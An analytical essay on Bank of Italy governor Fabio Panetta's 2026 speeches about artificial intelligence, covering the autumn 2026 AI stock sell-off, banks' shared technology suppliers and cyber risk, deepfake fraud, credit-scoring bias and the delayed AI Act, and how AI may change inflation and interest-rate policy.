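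Panetta's best evidence that prices could fall fast came from South Korea, where the stock market depends heavily on makers of data-centre components and had dropped 25 per cent in a few weeks. He mentioned the drop in a footnote and gave no cause, so it shows how sharply such a market can fall but not that chip margins were the reason. Hernández de Cos (2026), speaking as head of the Bank for International Settlements, had voiced similar worries in June. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, he listed an abrupt end to the AI investment boom and stretched valuations among the world economy's vulnerabilities.

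A fall in American shares would affect Italy mainly indirectly. Rising share prices had made American households richer and more willing to spend, and AI-related goods accounted for about half of the growth in world goods trade in 2025, according to the Bank of Italy. Italian banks also earn a good deal from fees, and Panetta said a sharp market correction could reduce that income.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

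Panetta (2026) gave the speech *La sfida dell'innovazione* in Kyiv on 21 September. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that he described valuations of AI's profitability as optimistic and saw a risk of sharp corrections.

The correction came within weeks. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

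The worry about financing fits Panetta's warning about debt, and the worry about returns fits his point in February that revenues would come late. He had not mentioned political limits on data centres. None of the three worries concerns new chip supply or cheaper models, which had taken up much of his attention in July. Yet chip shares fell much further than the Nasdaq. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). If companies build fewer data centres, chipmakers lose orders and their margins can shrink even without new competitors. Panetta had seen the threat to those margins as coming mainly from supply, but in November investors seem to have been more worried about demand.

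This supports his warning fairly well, with two reservations. Traders' explanations on the day of a fall are partly guesswork, and he never said when prices would fall, which makes his warning hard to prove wrong. The Nasdaq set its record in October, so anyone who sold in July because of his speech missed further gains before the drop. He did say that corrections could be sudden, as this one was. The drop also lasted, since the index stood at 24,187 after another fall on 4 December, according to the news agency Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

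The fall in share prices does not seem to have changed Panetta's view of AI. Two weeks after the worst day, he was in Fiuggi urging Italians to use it more, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. A technology can be useful even if shares in the companies developing it are overpriced.

### Banks that share the same suppliers

In late October 2026 Panetta said that in payments, sound technology would matter as much as sound balance sheets, according to Teleborsa's *Pagamenti, Panetta* (2026). A bank with plenty of capital can still fail its customers if its computers stop working.

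Much of that technology belongs to other companies. Developing it involves high fixed costs that only large banks can keep paying, so they do some of the work themselves and buy the rest, while small banks buy most of it. Panetta said outsourcing gives small banks access to innovation but can make them dependent on their providers over time.

Panetta warned in May 2026 that long supply chains concentrated among a few providers can turn a local disruption into a wide one. For example, two banks may buy lending software from rival companies that both run on the same cloud service. The banks look independent of each other, but a fault in the cloud service would stop the lending software at both.

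Suppose ten banks each lose one day a year to computer failure. If their systems are separate, the failures will usually fall on different days, and nine banks will be working while the tenth recovers. If all ten rely on one provider, they may all stop on the same day, and having an account at a second bank will not help customers. The harm to the economy is then much greater, even though each bank still loses only one day.

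Panetta does not discuss the argument on the other side. A large cloud company can spend far more on security than a small local bank, so a bank that moves to it may well have fewer failures. But the move also creates a small chance of a very large failure that hits many banks together. Each bank has good reason to accept that risk because it does not suffer the harm to everyone else, so someone has to look at the system as a whole.

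Supervisors found many banks badly prepared. In 2025 Panetta reported that boards were hardly involved, that inventories of IT systems were incomplete and that banks did too little to control access to sensitive data. A bank with an incomplete list of its systems cannot know which suppliers it depends on. About 40 per cent of the smaller banks said in self-assessments that they did not expect to comply fully with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, until that September.

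According to the Bank of Italy, banks, payment institutions and electronic money institutions had 80 per cent more IT incidents between 2023 and 2025 than in the previous three years, including twice as many cyber incidents. The incidents caused no significant losses, but Panetta thought they revealed weaknesses that nobody should underestimate.

These numbers do not show that AI caused the rise, and he did not claim that it had. The total grew almost as fast as cyber incidents, so ordinary faults must also have become much more common, unless cyber incidents already made up most of the total. Criminals' use of AI would not explain an increase in ordinary faults, but greater use of digital services and outside suppliers might, as might fuller reporting.

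Panetta's concern about AI and cyber risk is mostly about future threats. In May 2026 he mentioned news of advanced models that could find weaknesses in IT systems with unprecedented speed and depth. Banks can use such models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but criminals can use them to find and exploit the same flaws, so the outcome depends on who finds them first.

A bank has a harder task than an attacker because it has to deal with every serious flaw, while the attacker may need only one. The flawed software often belongs to a supplier, so the bank has to wait for a fix and then check that it does not break anything else. Defenders would gain time if they could use a new model before criminals could. The Bank of Italy is in contact with leading AI developers, but its stated aim is to use new models properly once they are publicly available, when criminals may have them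 too.

Panetta thought criminals would benefit most where banks' safeguards were inadequate. This suggests that small banks are most at risk, since with a few exceptions they lag behind on technology spending, whereas the largest Italian groups spend about as much as their European peers. He wants banks to invest their currently high profits in infrastructure and staff. In July he added that mergers can encourage spending on technology and cybersecurity. Mergers would also leave more customers depending on each bank's systems.

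### Exclusion, scams and credit decisions

Digital banking has been good for most Italians. Three in four Italians have access to internet banking, and in 2023 an online current account cost 70 per cent less than a traditional one. Panetta noted in 2025 that the share of households with an account had risen even as banks closed branches.

People who are uncomfortable online miss these savings, and as other customers stop using a branch, the bank has more reason to close it. Closures can also hurt small businesses. In early results from a survey of 5,000 very small firms, 7 per cent said that a branch they dealt with had closed in the previous two years. Three quarters of those, or about one in twenty of all the firms surveyed, complained, mostly about handling cash, getting credit or losing a source of financial advice, so the problem is limited. Panetta expects AI to speed up the move to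 digital services, so it contributes to the problem indirectly.

AI plays a more direct role in fraud. Criminals can use it to invent a false identity or to produce deepfakes, which are convincing imitations of a real person's face or voice. Panetta cited figures from CERTFin, which monitors cyber threats to Italian finance. It recorded no current accounts opened online with such techniques in 2023 and about 250 in 2024, out of 500,000 new accounts. The number is small, but it can include only detected fakes. Panetta worries most about inexperienced customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but the CERTFin figures reveal little about them and he gave no others.

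In May 2026 he named financial education and alternative dispute resolution as protections for these customers. The Arbitro Bancario Finanziario, for example, settles disputes between banks and customers out of court. In 2025 he had said that the Bank was working with the economy ministry, the Italian Banking Association and the post office to ensure fair access to financial services, and that this would need concrete commitments from the banks.

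Both protections depend heavily on the customer. Dispute resolution starts after the money has gone, and only if the victim knows how to complain. Education, on which Visco also relied, can teach people to be suspicious of unexpected requests, but it becomes less effective as the imitations improve. Panetta did not discuss in either speech whether banks should delay suspicious payments or who should bear the loss when a customer has been deceived, though rules on these matters would protect people who never attend a course.

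Panetta has addressed unfair credit decisions only briefly. In 2025 he was mostly positive about AI in lending. It can process more varied information than traditional models, and the Bank's research suggested that it could help creditworthy businesses with short credit histories to borrow. He added that banks must not use these tools unquestioningly, and that the tools need testing over long periods and different phases of the economic cycle. Such testing matters because a model trained on data from good years may misjudge borrowers in a recession.

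He also told banks to avoid distortions, especially in households' access to credit, and noted that the EU's law on AI covers the matter. He did not explain how distortions arise. For example, a model that learns from a bank's past loans may continue to turn down good applicants from a group or district if the bank used to do so. Visco had been more specific in his 2020 speech, which gave American examples.

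Panetta did not mention opacity when he spoke to the bankers in 2025. In his Concluding Remarks of 2026, he said that digital technology can refine credit assessment but mentioned neither bias nor opacity in lending. Visco raised the problem of black-box models in his Lincei lecture that same month. Panetta has not said what explanation a household should receive when a model rejects its loan application.

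## Regulation and the work of central banks

Panetta has said more about what rules on AI should achieve than about what they should contain. In his Concluding Remarks of May 2026, he asked for a clear framework that protects firms and citizens "without stifling experimentation". At the end of the speech, he said that the technological revolution would not spread prosperity by itself and that countries had to agree on global rules to protect pluralism, open markets, competition and the dignity of work.

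On 2 July Panetta linked this call for protection to appeals by Pope Leo XIV and Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella. The pope had issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May, and Mattarella had spoken in Venice in June about work in the age of AI. Panetta took from both that AI must serve people, the dignity of work, responsibility and freedom. He added the practical argument that people would otherwise see change as a threat. On this view protection helps adoption, because workers who expect to lose from a technology have reason to resist it.

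Panetta's two demands mostly concern different companies, so they conflict less than they seem to. Competition rules would bind the few developers that dominate the market, while clear rules on use matter most to the many firms that buy from them. A small manufacturer would gain from both, through lower prices and less legal risk. The demands do conflict over the dignity of work. A law requiring a person to review every automated decision about shifts or dismissals would protect workers but make experiments more expensive. Panetta does not say how he would balance the two.

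Worldwide agreement would also take much longer than clarifying European law, and firms that expect the rules to change again have a reason to wait. Panetta himself cites work on this problem by the OECD, the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD. Without clear and stable guidance, firms struggle to judge their legal risks and compliance costs, so they may delay or reduce investment.

Panetta did not name a body that could write the global rules. In the same speech he said the international order was in profound crisis, partly because countries use technology as a strategic weapon. Rules without the United States and China would miss most AI developers. Europe has limited leverage. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said at the bank's annual forum that Europe and the United States were "sort of hostage to each other", according to The Next Web (2026). But the EU can already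 apply its own competition law to any company that sells in its market, so that part of Panetta's programme could go ahead without a treaty.

### Europe's delays and the AI Act

Panetta mainly criticises the EU for being slow to do what it has already decided. By May 2026 it had presented fewer than half of the proposals on competitiveness and security that it had announced for 2025 and 2026, and had formally adopted less than a quarter of those it had presented. He blamed long negotiations, weak compromises, uneven application by member states and money that governments announce but do not spend.

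He called AI the emblematic case. The EU has a law on AI (the AI Act), a strategy for developing the industry (the AI Continent Action Plan) and a scheme to raise money for it (InvestAI). Under InvestAI, the EU had planned to invite bids for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, by the end of 2025, but it had published no calls by the middle of May.

The example does not fit well with his argument that the greatest gains go to those who adopt a technology. Gigafactories matter most for training the largest models. He sees Europe's advantage in the data that its factories have accumulated over many years, which outsiders can hardly buy or copy. Firms can use these data to adapt existing models to a particular industry, which usually takes far less computing power than building one from scratch. Delays in sharing data or in advising small firms would therefore hurt his plans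 more than a late gigafactory.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed. The Act classes the use of AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of such systems must check their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Banks that use the systems have duties too. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring.

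Banks can therefore score households with AI for sixteen more months without meeting these requirements. Ordinary banking supervision continues, as does the right that Visco described in 2020 to refuse a fully automated decision. But applicants whom a bank turns down cannot tell whether its model treats people like them worse than others, because finding out requires data on all applicants. A duty to check the model for bias before using it is therefore more useful to most customers than a right to object afterwards.

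The delay could help provide the clear rules Panetta wants, because it leaves time to finish the technical standards that will set out how companies can comply. But changing the timetable in the final week conflicts with his call for stable guidance. When he told banks in 2025 to avoid distortions in lending to households, he cited EU law, and much of the relevant law will now apply later. The high-risk class does not cover loans to companies.

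### Supervision and the contacts with AI developers

DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, already applies. Panetta said in May that the Bank was working with European institutions to put it into practice quickly and in a coordinated way. He said that banks remain responsible for protecting their systems and keeping them running even when they use outside providers, and that the providers have similar responsibilities.

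He also insisted that technology alone would not be enough. Senior management has to set up sound controls, assign responsibilities clearly and plan how to intervene in time. If a bank's lending model runs on another company's computers and fails on a Friday evening, someone at the bank needs the authority to switch to a backup or return to manual approval. Otherwise, the bank may wait for the provider to fix the fault while the provider waits for instructions.

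Responsibility is shared less equally than Panetta suggests. DORA leaves the bank fully responsible for its own compliance. European authorities can designate a large supplier as critical, inspect it and recommend changes, but they cannot order it to make them. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That requirement is hard to impose when many banks depend on the same supplier and have no alternative ready, which is the situation Panetta fears most.

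In May Panetta announced that the Bank was in contact with the leading global developers of AI, so that it could use new models to protect its own systems and those of Italian financial firms. He did not name any company, but Reuters linked the contacts to the American developer Anthropic and its Mythos model. The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* reported that the Bank had also opened talks with Italian lenders about using the technology. But the talks Panetta announced, which also included national authorities and the banks' IT suppliers, were about cyber defence. He did not mention lending or customer service in connection with them.

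In his speeches of 2 and 7 July, Panetta did not mention the contacts again. On 2 July he cited Anthropic's launch of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only as an example of progress in AI agents.

The contacts give the Bank two roles that are hard to combine. It needs the developers' help to defend Italian banks, but as a supervisor it also has to worry about those banks' dependence on a few suppliers. If most banks relied on the same model to find flaws, they would probably all miss the same ones. Panetta did not say how the Bank would manage this.

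### Forecasting and the timing of inflation

Panetta also has to think about AI when he helps to set interest rates for the euro area. In *Playing the long game*, presented at a research conference in Rome on 7 July, Panetta (2026) placed AI among several changes happening at once, including ageing, climate change and geopolitical division, which he called the "Great Reconfiguration". On 21 September he concentrated on AI when he spoke in Kyiv at a research conference of the Ukrainian and Polish central banks.

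In Kyiv he first discussed AI as a tool that can extract information from large sets of unstructured data and find patterns that traditional methods miss, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Official output figures are published weeks after the period they cover. In the meantime, companies publish results, advertise jobs and comment on their orders. A language model could score thousands of these texts for signs of rising or falling demand, and economists could add the scores to their usual forecasting models.

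Forecasting with AI calls for caution because patterns from past data become less reliable when the economy changes, as Panetta thinks is happening now. Tests on past events can also overstate a language model's accuracy, because its training texts may include accounts of what happened next. It makes sense to use AI to assess the current economy more quickly, but it is less likely to solve the problem of forecasting an economy that AI itself is transforming.

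AI affects demand and supply at different times. Nordqvist (2026), in *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*, gives the fullest press account of this argument. Companies are already spending on computing capacity, energy and specialised staff, which raises demand in the most technologically advanced countries. Until the supply of these scarce inputs grows, their prices rise and can push up inflation. Rising share prices also add to demand early on, as Panetta said in his July speech to the bankers. Later, higher productivity lets the economy produce more, which usually eases the pressure on prices.

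In the meantime, inflation depends on how AI affects workers. If AI mainly creates new tasks and people expect to earn more, they may spend some of the money before the productivity gains arrive, which would prolong inflation. If it mainly automates existing work, income shifts towards the owners of capital and anxious workers save more, so inflation would fall sooner. Central banks therefore need to know who gains from AI, according to the summary of the speech in Reuters' *AI gains' distribution will shape inflation, ECB's Panetta says* (2026).

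In this hypothetical example, an economy can produce €1,000 billion of goods and services a year without pushing up inflation, and spends exactly that. From year 1, data centres add €10 billion a year to spending. Productivity gains come later, raising capacity by €10 billion by year 3 and €20 billion by year 5. The table shows spending minus capacity, in billions of euros.

| Year | Households spend as before | Households expect higher pay and spend 5 more | Households fear for their jobs and spend 5 less |
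| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +10 | +15 | +5 |
| 3 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| 5 | −10 | −5 | −15 |

The central bank needs a higher interest rate to discourage borrowing and spending when spending exceeds capacity, and a lower one when spending falls short. In year 3 the right rate is high in one case and low in another, although the data centres and the productivity gains are identical. So even a central bank that knew exactly how much AI would add to output could set the wrong rate. If it cut rates in year 1 because it expected the extra capacity of year 5, it would add to spending that was already €10 billion too high. In a real economy, spending would tend to catch up with capacity as incomes rose, so the shortfall in year 5 would be temporary.

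Panetta did not predict which kind of household behaviour would prevail. At the ECB forum, Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave a good reason not to make such predictions. Kitco's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports him as saying that nobody knew when the internet was born that it would create a million and a half jobs for Uber drivers. Most policymakers at the forum agreed that it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains, The Next Web reported.

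Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board who spoke at the Rome conference the evening before Panetta, doubts that households would add much to inflation early on. In the simplest theory, people recognise at once that AI will make them permanently richer and spend more straight away. Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, finds it hardly realistic that they could know the size and duration of future gains. People are also attached to their consumption habits and very uncertain about how AI will affect their own incomes. If they are slow to learn and to adjust their spending, the early effect on inflation is much weaker.

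This is a good objection to one part of Panetta's argument. In the illustration, it would remove most of the extra €5 billion that optimistic households spend in year 1. The €10 billion for data centres would remain, because companies spend that money whatever households believe.

AI may affect the euro area differently. The area lags behind the leaders in AI and so gets less of the investment boom, but its firms still buy chips and other scarce equipment on world markets. Prices could therefore rise without much of a boost to European demand, and the ECB can do little about chip prices. Panetta also said in Kyiv that differences in how fast countries adopt AI could alter trade, capital flows and exchange rates. A weaker euro, for example, would make imported technology even more expensive.

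### Why the same interest rate may work differently

AI could also change how interest rates affect inflation. When the ECB raises rates, borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, and sellers eventually restrain their prices. The last step is often slow because many firms review prices only occasionally. In Rome, Panetta argued that AI could help firms process information about costs and demand faster and change prices more often. Inflation might then respond more quickly and sharply to financing conditions. That would help the ECB, since reducing inflation by a given amount would probably mean a smaller loss of output if firms cut prices sooner instead of selling less.

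But firms that can lower prices quickly when demand weakens can also raise them quickly when energy becomes expensive. Earlier in the same speech, Panetta said that digital tools had made price changes much faster and that large cost shocks may now reach customers sooner. AI could therefore make inflation easier to bring down but also quicker to rise.

Digital banking may also strengthen monetary policy. Savers can compare deposit rates on their phones and move their money, so banks have to pass on a rise in the ECB's rate sooner. Visco had worried in 2023 that this ease of moving money could speed up a bank run.

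Other changes weaken the effect of interest rates. Pensioners buy fewer homes and durable goods, the purchases that depend most on rates, and may be less inclined to use digital tools. Companies that invest for strategic reasons, such as cyber security or safer suppliers, pay less attention to the cost of borrowing. Investment in data centres may also depend less on rates while technology companies pay for it out of profits. Panetta says many of them are now borrowing, and the more they borrow, the more a rise in rates should restrain them. He concluded that the effect of a rate change is becoming less predictable and that central banks must keep reassessing it.

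Central banks also find it hard to tell in real time whether growth is structural or part of a cycle. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent in a year when the ECB thought 1 per cent was sustainable. If AI has made workers more productive, the growth can continue, and raising rates would stop it unnecessarily. If the cause is a temporary burst of investment, the economy is overheating and low rates will feed inflation. The output figures look the same in both cases. Inflation should eventually reveal the difference, but in 2026 war had also pushed up energy prices, which made inflation harder to interpret.

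Several simultaneous structural changes make the diagnosis harder. AI needs a great deal of energy and water, so its growth depends partly on the supply of clean power, though AI may also help save energy. Geopolitical conflict can cut off access to data and critical inputs. An ageing workforce may lack the skills to use the technology.

Economists often judge whether policy is tight or loose by comparing the interest rate with the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Estimates for the euro area are generally around 2 per cent before adjusting for inflation. AI could raise the neutral rate by making investment more attractive, or lower it by increasing inequality and companies' profit margins. Nordqvist reports that Panetta therefore wants policy to depend more on actual changes in activity, demand and inflation than on such estimates. Panetta had made a similar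 case in the Financial Times in March 2025, before his speeches on AI and monetary policy.

A change in interest rates takes many months to have its full effect, so a central bank that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Panetta proposes testing each decision against several scenarios for productivity, energy prices and expectations, and preferring one that works tolerably well in most of them. He said the ECB's quarter-point rate rise in June 2026 had met that standard. He justified the rise by citing a worse inflation outlook, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the need to keep inflation expectations stable. None of these reasons concerned AI, so the approach has yet to be tested on the problem he describes.

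In Kyiv he extended the argument to central banks' credibility, the public's confidence that they will do what they promise. He said central banks build it over years through solid institutions, rigorous policy and difficult reforms, and that extreme circumstances test it. Besides stable prices and independence, it now also depends on whether central banks understand deep changes in the economy and can respond without losing sight of their mandate, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. In Rome he had said that computer science, political science and climate science were becoming part of central banks' toolkit.

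This sets a demanding standard, and it is in tension with his call in July for "intellectual humility". A central bank that stakes its reputation on understanding AI will lose some of that reputation if it misjudges the technology, as every forecaster probably will at some point. It is safer to promise stable prices and be open about what nobody yet knows. Understanding who gains from AI also does not enable the ECB to change who gains. It sets one interest rate for twenty-odd countries and cannot use it to move income from the owners of data centres to the workers they displace. That task falls to governments.
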